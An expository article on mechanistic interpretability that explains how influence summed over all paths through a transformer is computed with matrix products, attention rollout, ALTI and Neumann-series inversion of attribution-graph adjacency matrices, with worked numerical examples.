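# Summing influence over all paths through a transformer with matrix products and Neumann series

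## Paths through a transformer and why they cannot be listed one by one

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. To explain a single prediction, researchers often draw the computation as a directed graph whose nodes are parts of the network, with an arrow from each node to every node it contributes to directly. A node near the start also affects the prediction indirectly, along every chain of arrows from it to the output. Path-sum methods compute the combined effect of all those chains as a single number.

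The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They work because much of a transformer's computation is addition and matrix multiplication, and an analyst can hold the nonlinear parts at the values they took on the prompt under study.

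### The residual stream and attention heads

Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write what one layer does to a token's vector x as two updates:

x_mid = x + the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both updates add to the vector at a token position, so at any depth that vector equals the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Layer 2 can thus act on layer 7 directly, even if layers 3 to 6 contribute nothing.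 Multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one gives the strength of that connection, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities.

An attention head moves information between token positions. Its output at position i is the sum over j of α(i, j) · W_OV · x_j, where x_j is the residual stream vector at position j. The attention pattern α is a table of numbers that set how much position i takes from position j, and the fixed matrix W_OV (for "output-value") determines what the head moves. The model computes the pattern from the residual stream through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add to 1, so the pattern depends nonlinearly on the input. If the pattern is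 held fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors x_j.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore layer normalization (a rescaling step), the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

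### Features and transcoders

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (the entries are its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their 2021 analysis because they had made little progress in understanding them, although these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. One difficulty is that a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts.

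Later work replaces the neurons with features. A feature is a direction in the model's vector space that responds to a narrow range of inputs and is learned by a sparse dictionary, a wide auxiliary network trained so that few of its units are active at once. The relevant dictionary for path sums is the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. In Dunefsky and colleagues' version, each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the MLP's input, plus a bias. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the preactivation into the activation. The transcoder's output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector. Training penalizes the squared difference between this output and the true MLP output. It also penalizes the sum of the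 activations, which keeps most features at zero on any given token.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and adds to the predicted output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. Between two ordinary MLP layers, the effect of one direction on another passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. When a transcoder replaces the MLPs, the nonlinearity is inside each feature, and the connection from one feature to the next is a plain product of vectors.

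Transcoders predict MLP outputs imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, then tested it on prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts. When they analyze a single prompt, they therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back in as a constant.

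### The attribution graph

The attribution graph of Ameisen and colleagues describes one prompt and has four kinds of node:

- token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt;
- active features, each at a given token position;
- error nodes, which carry the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct;
- output logits, for the likeliest next tokens.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that builds these graphs, stores each graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with one number for each pair of nodes.

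Two quantities describe an edge from a source s to a target t. The virtual weight w(s→t) is the change in the target's preactivation per unit of the source's activation, with attention patterns and normalization factors frozen at their values on the prompt. The edge attribution multiplies this by the source's activation a(s):

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

It is the amount the source adds to the target's preactivation on this prompt. Adding up the attributions of all incoming edges gives the preactivation h(t), apart from any constant bias. (The formula for h(t) printed in *Circuit Tracing* has w where the sum requires A.)

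In the simplest case, an ordinary transcoder feature acts on a later one at the same token with no attention head in between, and w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this number does not depend on the prompt, while the activation does. Attention adds terms because a head can carry the decoder vector from one position to another, multiplying it by W_OV and the attention weight, and a second head can carry the result further. In a full attribution graph, w(s→t) is the sum over all such linear routes from source to target.

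Paths therefore run through attention heads and residual connections within a single edge, and through intermediate features from one edge to the next across the graph. The arithmetic is the same at both levels, and a graph small enough to work through by hand illustrates this.

### A graph with three paths

Consider a small example with two inputs, e1 and e2, each with activation 1; three ReLU features, f1, f2 and f3; and one output, y. It has no biases or error nodes.

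| Edge | Virtual weight w | Source activation | Edge attribution A |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1→f1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| e2→f2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f1→f3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| f2→f3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| f3→y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f1→y | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Feature f1 receives 2 and f2 receives 1. Feature f3 receives 2 from f1 and −1 from f2, so its preactivation is 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The output receives 1 from f3 and 1 from f1, so y = 2.

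Neither input has an edge to y, so the direct edges into the output give no information about how e1 and e2 matter. For that, one has to follow the paths. The weight of a path is the product of the edge weights along it. With virtual weights as the edge weights, the graph has these paths from input to output:

- e1→f1→f3→y, with weight 2 × 1 × 1 = 2
- e1→f1→y, with weight 2 × 0.5 = 1
- e2→f2→f3→y, with weight 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1

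The path sum between two nodes is the sum of the weights of all paths that connect them. It is 2 + 1 = 3 from e1 to y and −1 from e2 to y. An input's contribution to y is its path sum times its activation. Both activations are 1 here, so e1 contributes +3 and e2 contributes −1, which add up to 2, the value of y. The match is exact because every path into y starts at an input and all three features are active. In a real graph, paths also start at error nodes, which account for part of the output.

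The influence along a path includes only the activation of the feature at the start of the path. Multiplying edge attributions would also include the activation of every intermediate feature, so the result would differ.

### How fast paths multiply

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Even if we count only the attention heads, a path has 13 options at each layer, since it can stay on the residual stream or pass through one of the 12 heads. Over 12 layers this gives 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13, paths, which is too many to list one by one.

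The total can be broken down by how many heads each route passes through. One route goes straight from embedding to output, 144 pass through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. About 8.9 trillion (12^12) pass through a head in every layer. Elhage and colleagues call a chain of heads a virtual attention head, and note that the number of two-head chains grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of three-head chains with the cube.

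A machine that evaluated a billion routes per second would get through all 13^12 in about six and a half hours, so listing them at this size is wasteful but possible. Doubling the depth squares the count, and the same machine would then need some 17 billion years. Token positions also multiply the count, even without added depth. A head can move information from any position to itself or to a later one, so a route through 12 given heads from the first token of a ten-token prompt to the last can take 167,960 different sequences of positions.

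Attribution graphs have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token position, and graphs with millions of edges even for short prompts. Suppose one position has 102 active features, six in each of the 17 layers that their transcoder covers in the 18-layer model, and that the embedding and every feature connect to all features in later layers and to one logit. This graph has only 5,101 edges, but it has 7^17 paths from the embedding to the logit, about 2.3 × 10^14, because at each of the 17 layers a path either goes through one of the six features or skips the layer.

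There is some evidence that only a few of the paths matter in other networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, rewrote image-recognition networks with skip connections as collections of paths. A network with n blocks has 2^n paths (*Multi-Residual Networks*, 2016). In a 110-layer network, Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

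A path can have a negligible effect alone, while a million such paths together have a large one. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of all two-head chains in a two-layer attention-only model, where no individual chain looked important. They froze the attention patterns and first ran the model without adding any head's output to the residual stream, which leaves only the direct path. They saved the head outputs computed in that run and inserted them in the next, which adds the paths through one head. Each further run uses the outputs saved from the run before and includes paths one head longer. The change in loss between successive runs measures what each path length adds. The two-head chains added little, though the researchers suspected that such chains could matter more in larger models.

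Dunefsky and colleagues trace paths greedily. They start from a feature of interest, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, keep only those, and repeat the search from each one. This produces a readable list of strong paths. But the first step can drop a source that acts through thousands of weak paths, and the list doesn't show how much influence is missing.

### Adding without listing

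The total takes little computation because shared factors can be taken out of the sum, as in ab + ac = a(b + c). In the small graph, both paths from e1 start with the edge e1→f1. Listed separately, they contribute 2 × 1 × 1 and 2 × 0.5. Taking out the shared factor gives 2 × (1 × 1 + 0.5) = 2 × 1.5 = 3, where the number in brackets is the sum over paths from f1 to y.

The same step works at any node. Write S(v) for the path sum from node v to the output y. Every path from v begins with exactly one edge, to some neighbour u, and continues with a path from u to y. If one groups the paths by their first edge, w(v→u) comes out as a common factor and the rest of each group adds up to S(u). So

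S(v) = the sum over all neighbours u that v points to, of w(v→u) · S(u)

with S(y) = 1. A transformer's graph has no loops, so one can work backwards from the output, and each neighbour's value is ready when it is needed:

- S(f3) = 1
- S(f2) = −1 × S(f3) = −1
- S(f1) = 0.5 + 1 × S(f3) = 1.5
- S(e1) = 2 × S(f1) = 3
- S(e2) = 1 × S(f2) = −1

These are the totals found by listing. The saving is trivial here, but it grows with depth because each node's path sum is computed once and reused for every path that arrives at that node.

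Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training neural networks, uses this recursion with derivatives in place of the weights. *Why Backprop Goes Backward* (Gundersen, 2018) derives backpropagation from the multivariable chain rule. The derivative of the output with respect to a node is the sum of the messages that arrive from the nodes it feeds. *The many incarnations of computational graphs, linearization, and dynamic programming* (Saghir, 2017) groups backpropagation with belief propagation and the Viterbi algorithm, two older methods from probabilistic modelling that also combine values along exponentially many paths by reusing intermediate results.

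If each head in the 12-layer stack multiplied its input by a single number, the sum over all paths would be a product of 12 brackets, one per layer, each adding 1 for the residual connection to the 12 numbers for the heads. Expanding this product gives 13^12 terms, one per path, but evaluating it without expanding takes only 144 additions and 11 multiplications. Real heads multiply by matrices, but the same method works because the distributive law also holds for matrices, as long as their order stays the same.

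This factoring works only if an edge has the same weight for every path that crosses it. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proves that the output of an attention-only network with skip connections is a sum over sequences of heads, but notes that these paths can interact because, in a normal run, attention patterns depend on the whole input. Freezing the patterns gives each edge one fixed weight. In the single-position graph above, the recursion can then sum all 2.3 × 10^14 paths with at most one multiplication for each of the 5,101 edges. Along the way, it also yields the path sum from every feature to the logit.

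## Multiplying one matrix per layer

The recursion in the previous section handles one node at a time. In a network with layers, we can handle a whole layer at once by writing its edge weights as a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the path sums.

### Why an entry of the product is a sum over routes

Take two tokens and two layers. In the matrix M1 for the first layer, the entry in row i and column j is the weight of the edge from token j, as it enters the layer, to token i, as it leaves. M2 does the same for the second layer:

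M1 = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.4, 0.6]]

M2 = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.2, 0.8]]

A route from token 1 at the input to token 2 at the output must pass through one of the two positions between the layers. The route through position 1 has weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the route through position 2 has weight 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the path sum is 0.50. The rule for multiplying matrices prescribes the same calculation for row 2, column 1 of the product:

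(M2·M1)(2,1) = M2(2,1) · M1(1,1) + M2(2,2) · M1(2,1)

The product is [[0.75, 0.25], [0.50, 0.50]], and each of its four entries is the sum over two paths. The first layer's matrix is on the right because it acts first.

The same argument holds for a third layer. Entry (i, j) of M3·(M2·M1) sums, over every position k between layers 2 and 3, the weight of the last edge from k to i times the total for all routes from j to k. With n tokens and L layers, there are n^(L−1) routes between any two tokens. For 10 tokens and 12 layers, that is 100 billion routes per pair, but 11 matrix products of 1,000 multiplications each give the totals for all 100 pairs.

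### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) applied this calculation to attention weights to estimate how much each input token matters to a token in a late layer. The late layer's own attention weights are a poor guide because they apply to the vectors entering that layer, each of which already mixes information from many tokens. In their examples, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

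Their method, attention rollout, has four steps:

1. Average the attention patterns of a layer's heads to get one matrix W.
2. Add the identity matrix I for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own vector.
3. Halve the result so that every row adds to 1 again, which gives M = 0.5·W + 0.5·I.
4. Multiply the matrices M of all the layers.

M1 above could come from a layer with two heads. Suppose token 2 puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on tokens 1 and 2 in one head, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the identity matrix gives 0.8 and 1.2, and halving gives the second row of M1, 0.4 and 0.6.

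Expanding the product for two layers shows which routes it contains:

(0.5·I + 0.5·W2)(0.5·I + 0.5·W1) = 0.25 · (I + W1 + W2 + W2·W1)

The four terms correspond to using only the residual connections, using attention in layer 1 only, using it in layer 2 only, and using it in both. All four get the same weight, regardless of what the network computes. With 12 layers there are 4,096 such terms, and those that use attention in four to eight of the layers have 85% of the total weight. The term that uses only residual connections has 1/4,096 of it. Abnar and Zuidema noticed that the residual connections fade in the higher layers of their rollout maps, which is hard to avoid when every layer gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half.

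The calculation uses only attention patterns. It ignores the MLPs, layer normalization and the W_OV matrices, so a weight of 0.8 on a token counts as 0.8 even if the vector that the head moves from there is close to zero. Because every entry is positive or zero, a head that pushes the output away from a word adds to that word's score just as much as a head that promotes it. Averaging the heads treats them as equally important. Abnar and Zuidema describe a variant for studying one head in the top layer, but they still merge the heads in all the layers below, since the MLP after each layer mixes what the heads have written.

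### Maximum flow

Multiplying the weights along a path treats each edge as passing on a fixed proportion of whatever reaches it. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each edge weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. The narrowest pipe in a chain limits what can get through, so a path can carry only as much as its smallest edge weight allows.

In the two-layer example, the route through position 1 has edges of 0.9 and 0.2 and counts for 0.2, while the route through position 2 has edges of 0.4 and 0.8 and counts for 0.4. The flow is their sum, 0.6, whereas rollout gives 0.50. The two values can be added because the routes share no edge. If both routes had to continue over one further edge with weight 0.5, only 0.5 could pass, so the sum would be too high. Attention flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, which finds the largest total that stays within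 every edge's capacity.

The results are not shares of anything. The flow from token 2 at the input to token 2 at the output is 0.7, and 0.6 + 0.7 exceeds 1. The method is also slower: Abnar and Zuidema give its cost as growing with d²n⁴ for d layers and n tokens, against dn² for rollout. (The rollout figure fits the case where one follows a single output token back through the layers. The full table of all pairs takes n³ per layer with ordinary matrix multiplication.)

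### The tests of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The model was right 96% of the time. To estimate how much each token mattered, they replaced the tokens one by one with a placeholder for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then computed rank correlations between these changes and the three attention-based scores on 2,000 test sentences.

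| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the upper layers, rollout and flow both did far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer did about as well as rollout at the top, so the main benefit on this task was not having to know which layer to look at. Results also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of around 0.25 for rollout. Correlations with a second measure, the size of the gradient at each input token, were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow in the last layer. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow was the more reliable of the two methods.

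The advantage almost vanished on a pretrained model. For DistilBERT, a compact language model trained in this case to classify the sentiment of sentences, all three scores had correlations between 0.08 and 0.14 with the gradients on 100 samples. The paper also warns against using either method unchanged on decoders, the type of transformer that generates text. A token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens collect extra weight for reasons unrelated to their content.

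### Replacing attention weights with measured contributions

Later work kept the matrix product but changed the matrix entries. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) builds on ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which some of the same researchers had published earlier that year. ALTI starts from the vector that an attention block produces at position i. With the attention pattern and the normalization factor frozen, this vector is the sum of one part from each token j, plus a constant. Each part includes the effect of W_OV in every head, and token i's own part also includes the residual connection.

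ALTI then scores each part by how close it lies to the whole. Let x be the output vector and T_j the part from token j, and let ‖·‖ be the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The raw score is

max(0, ‖x‖ − ‖x − T_j‖)

and dividing by the total over all tokens makes the scores add to 1. Suppose x = (3, 1), with parts (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) from three tokens. The size of x is 4, and the distances from x to the parts are 1, 2 and 5. The raw scores are therefore 3, 2 and 0, and the contributions are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Value vectors now count, and the share of the residual connection comes from a measurement. The sign is still missing, though. The third token changes the output, and the method gives it zero because it pushes against the total.

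Multiplying the contribution matrices of all the layers gives the path sums, as in rollout. Ferrando and colleagues measured how much of each token's final encoder vector came from the input token at the same position. This share was 41% in a 6-layer German–English translation model and more than 47% in a 12-layer multilingual model.

Their extension, ALTI+, covers translation models with both an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation and takes information from the encoder at every one of its layers. A path from a source word can thus enter the decoder at any layer. To include all of these paths, Ferrando and colleagues carry a running total up through the decoder:

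R_l = D_l · R_(l−1) + C_l · E

E is the product of the encoder's matrices, C_l holds the contributions from the encoder to decoder layer l, and D_l holds the contributions from the previous decoder layer. The first term covers the paths that entered the decoder at earlier layers, and the second adds those that enter at layer l.

One layer's contributions were compared with word alignments that people had made for 508 sentence pairs. The alignment error rate (lower is better) was 47.7 for raw attention and 38.8 for the measured contributions. Two earlier methods, based on the lengths of the moved vectors, scored 41.4 and 42.5. Much of the error in raw attention came from the end-of-sentence token, which received large weights but contributed almost nothing. Attention to this token rose when the decoder relied on the translation so far, so it seems to have been a way of skipping the source.

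The alignment test doesn't evaluate the product over layers, since it uses only the fifth layer of the 6-layer model. In a second experiment, which used the full path sums, Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations (fluent translations unconnected to the source) by inserting an unknown-word token into the translation. When the model hallucinated, the measured contribution of the source sentence dropped, as expected if the model was ignoring the source.

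ALTI+ traces influence only as far as the last layer's vector, so it does not explain why the model chose one word over another. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) adds that step for models that generate text. A word's logit is a sum of updates from all the layers, and each attention update splits into one signed amount per token position. Since a position in a middle layer already holds a mixture of input tokens, the paper uses ALTI's path sums to divide that position's amount among the inputs. In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a word's logit. An input token that makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

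The last step of this method, called ALTI-Logit, can therefore produce positive or negative contributions, while the earlier steps still use only positive proportions. The method does not divide the MLPs' own updates to the logit among the input tokens.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on sentences where grammar dictates which earlier word decides the next one, such as a subject noun that determines whether "has" or "have" follows. They measured how high each method ranked the deciding word as a reason for choosing the correct form over the wrong one. On GPT-2 and several other models, ALTI-Logit ranked it higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting tokens did. A simpler version without the path sums did about equally well overall, and the path sums helped mainly when the deciding word was far from the prediction. Agreement with grammar is indirect evidence that a method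 identifies what the model used, because a model can choose the right verb form from some other cue.

### Why rollout loses information with depth

Rollout and ALTI use row-stochastic matrices, whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows each sum to 1. Each row of a product M2·M1 is therefore a weighted average of the rows of M1, and these averages are closer together than the rows of M1. The rows become more alike as more layers are multiplied.

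Suppose every layer has the matrix [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]], which is the rollout matrix for uniform attention between two tokens. The rows differ by 0.5 in each column. Two layers give [[0.625, 0.375], [0.375, 0.625]], with a difference of 0.25, and the difference halves with each further layer. After 12 layers it is 0.5^12, or about 0.0002, and both rows are (0.5, 0.5) to three decimal places. A matrix with identical rows has rank one, and an analyst can use it to see which input tokens carry weight overall but not which of them matter to which output.

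Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analyze this with the Dobrushin coefficient κ from Markov chain theory. The coefficient is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows have no column where both are nonzero. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, so multiplying the coefficients of the layers gives an upper bound on κ for the product of their matrices. If κ is small, all rows are close to the average row, because the absolute differences between any row and the average sum to at most 2κ.

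For a single layer with attention matrix W, they bound the coefficient from both sides:

(n − 2) / (2(n − 1)) ≤ κ(0.5·I + 0.5·W) ≤ 0.5 · (1 + κ(W))

With many tokens, the lower bound approaches one half, so the residual connection keeps any single layer from removing much more than half of the difference between tokens. The upper bound alone does not prove that the rows converge, because κ(W) could approach 1 in later layers, so convergence has to be measured.

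Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. The coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test data, was 0.17 for 3 layers, 0.00076 for 11 and 0.0000015 for 20. It almost exactly halved with each additional layer, as in the two-token example. The accuracy of the predictions hardly changed with depth, even though the rollout in the deepest networks was nearly the same for every output token.

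Rola (2026) proved in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that the upper bound is exact if and only if, for some pair of tokens whose rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Random matrices meet this condition 24–30% of the time. In DINOv2, a family of image models, it held for 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer once Rola excluded the special tokens that do not correspond to an image patch. In transformers that he trained on tabular data, it held for only 11–44% of combinations.

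The bound greatly overstates the coefficient of the whole rollout, even where it is exact at nearly every layer. For the three sizes of DINOv2, the average bound was 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065, while the measured coefficients of the averaged rollouts were 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. The gap comes from multiplying the coefficients layer by layer and from averaging over images. Rollout therefore loses the distinctions between tokens faster in practice than one would expect from the bound.

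*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) found that rank decays faster in products of attention matrices from a trained transformer than in products of random matrices. The paper's explanation is that the factors depend on one another. As the vectors entering a layer become more alike, the layer's attention matrix moves closer to rank one.

This property of the rollout need not hold for the network itself. The rollout of the largest DINOv2 model, with a coefficient of 0.0022, implies that all image patches end up with nearly the same vector. The model could not then support tasks such as labelling each pixel or estimating depth from a single image, but it does both. Rola concludes that whatever keeps the patch vectors different must lie in the parts that rollout omits, such as the value projections, the MLPs and the learned scaling of the residual connection.

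In decoders, the rows converge to putting all their weight on the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0, …) at every layer, and weight that reaches it never leaves. For two tokens with uniform attention over what each can see, each layer's rollout matrix is [[1, 0], [0.25, 0.75]]. After 12 layers, the second token's row puts 97% of its weight on the first token. This makes Abnar and Zuidema's warning about early tokens more serious in deeper models. Rola left decoders out of his tests because the mask would determine the coefficient more than mixing between tokens would.

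### The exact version for attribution-graph edges

The same multiplication gives an exact result if each layer's matrix holds what the layer really does to the vectors. The edges of an attribution graph rest on this version. With attention patterns and normalization factors frozen, a layer has a matrix for each pair of positions instead of a single number:

B(i, j) = [I if i = j] + the sum over heads h of α_h(i, j) · OV_h

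Here OV_h is the W_OV matrix of head h with the frozen normalization included. These blocks, arranged in a grid, form one large matrix B for the layer, and B acts on the residual stream vectors of all tokens at once.

The MLP does not appear in B because Ameisen and colleagues treat its output as a constant when they compute an edge. The graph already shows influence through an MLP as a path through transcoder features, so including that influence in the edge would count it twice.

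Multiplying the layer matrices between a source at layer ℓ_s and a target at layer ℓ_t gives the frozen Jacobian J, the table of how much each entry of the target position's vector changes per unit of change in each entry of the source position's vector. To see that J is a path sum, multiply out the brackets. Each term picks one item from every layer, either the identity, which leaves the information where it is, or a head and a position to move from. Ameisen and colleagues write the term for a path p as the matrix product π_p of these choices, so that

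J = the sum of π_p over all paths p from source to target

A path with one attention step contributes α · OV for that head, because its other factors are all identity matrices. The paths are the same routes through heads and residual connections counted in the previous section, 13 per layer in GPT-2 small, except that they now include token positions.

The virtual weight between two features follows from J. For an ordinary transcoder, it is the source's decoder vector times J times the target's encoder vector. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its weight is a sum of such terms, one for each layer it writes to before the target reads:

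A(s→t) = a(s) · the sum over layers ℓ, from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1, of dec_ℓ(s) · J(ℓ→ℓ_t) · enc(t)

A token embedding takes the place of the decoder vector when the source is an input token.

The difference from rollout is visible even when every vector has only one entry. Take the average attention matrices behind M1 and M2, which are W1 = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.8, 0.2]] and W2 = [[0.4, 0.6], [0.4, 0.6]], and let each layer have one head. Let the head in layer 1 multiply what it moves by −0.5, and the head in layer 2 by 2. The layer matrices are then

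B1 = I − 0.5·W1 = [[0.6, −0.1], [−0.4, 0.9]]

B2 = I + 2·W2 = [[1.8, 1.2], [0.8, 2.2]]

The entry of B2·B1 from token 1 to token 2 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 2.2 × (−0.4) = −0.4. The three routes sum to the same value: −0.4 for attention in layer 1 only, +0.8 for attention in layer 2 only, and −0.8 for attention in both. Rollout gave +0.50 for the same attention patterns, but in this small network, raising token 1 actually lowers the output at token 2. The routes also partly cancel, a problem covered in the section on signs and normalization.

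The full product is [[0.6, 0.9], [−0.4, 1.9]]. Its rows differ by 1 in each column, as the rows of the identity matrix did before any layer acted. Rollout had cut the difference to 0.25 after the same two layers. That reduction comes entirely from rollout's halving step, because both attention matrices have identical rows and so add the same amount to both tokens. The frozen Jacobian has no halving step. Its rows need not add to 1 and its entries can be negative, so the argument that rollout tends towards a rank-one matrix does not apply to it. A product of frozen layer maps can still have nearly identical rows, but only if the network's weights make them so.

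Computing the edges doesn't require building the large matrices. For 10 tokens in GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, each B would be a 7,680 × 7,680 matrix with about 59 million entries. Ameisen and colleagues start from the target's encoder vector and run an ordinary backward pass through the model, blocking the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. This multiplies the vector by one layer map after another, producing J · enc(t) for every earlier layer and position. The dot product with each source's decoder vector, scaled by that source's activation, gives the edge from that source to the target.

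One matrix per layer is enough to sum the paths within an edge because the residual connection turns every jump over a layer into a step with weight 1. Attribution graphs have no such steps between features, so an edge can go straight from layer 2 to layer 7, and paths between the same two nodes can have different numbers of edges. We can sum those paths by putting all the edges into a single matrix and inverting the identity minus that matrix, as the next section explains.

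## Inverting the adjacency matrix of a graph without loops

Let A be a square matrix with one row and one column for every node of the graph. The entry in row t and column s is the virtual weight w(s→t), or 0 if the graph has no edge from s to t. (Written with an arrow, A(s→t) still means the edge attribution.) For the small graph with two inputs, three features and one output, A is:

| Target | e1 | e2 | f1 | f2 | f3 | y |
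|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Edges of any length fit into this matrix. The edge f1→y, which skips f3, is just another entry in the last row.

### Powers of the matrix

As with the layer matrices in the previous section, the entry of A² in row t and column s is the sum of w(s→m) · w(m→t) over every node m. Missing edges have weight zero, so this sum is the total weight of all two-edge paths from s to t.

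Each further multiplication by A adds one edge to the end of every path, so the entries of A^k sum the paths with exactly k edges.

These are the nonzero entries for the small graph:

| From → to | A | A² | A³ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1→f1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| e2→f2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f1→f3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f2→f3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| e1→f3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| e2→f3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
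| f3→y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f2→y | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| f1→y | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| e1→y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e2→y | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The path e1→f1→y has two edges and contributes its weight of 1 to A². The path that also visits f3 has three edges and contributes 2 to A³. No path has four edges, so A⁴ contains only zeros. The paths into y total 3 for e1 and −1 for e2, as in the backward recursion.

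In *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash*, Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2023) write out the case of four nodes with every possible forward edge. The inverse's entry from the first node to the last is a sum of four products, one for the direct edge, two for the paths through one intermediate node, and one for the path through both. Each additional node would double the number of products.

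### Why the series ends

In a graph without loops, you can always order the nodes so that every edge points from an earlier node to a later one. For a transformer, sorting the nodes by layer is enough, because a feature can only affect features in later layers. In this order, every nonzero entry of A lies below the diagonal, as in the first table, so A is strictly lower triangular.

Each edge moves at least one place down the order, so a path with k edges ends at least k places after its start. With N nodes, no two of them are N places apart, and no path can have N edges. Hence A^N = 0, which makes A nilpotent. Multiplying out the brackets now gives

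(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + A^(N−1)) = I − A^N = I

because all the terms in between cancel. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A. Its first term, I, stands for the path with no edges from each node to itself. Subtracting it leaves the sum over all real paths:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I

The argument depends only on the positions of the nonzero entries, so the path sum is exact and finite however large the weights are. The inverse always exists because I − A has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1.

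In practice the series ends long before the N-th power, because the number of layers limits the length of a path. Adding active features or token positions makes the matrix larger but doesn't make the series longer. The single-position graph from the first section, with 102 features in 17 layers, has 104 nodes, but its longest path has 18 edges, so A^19 is zero.

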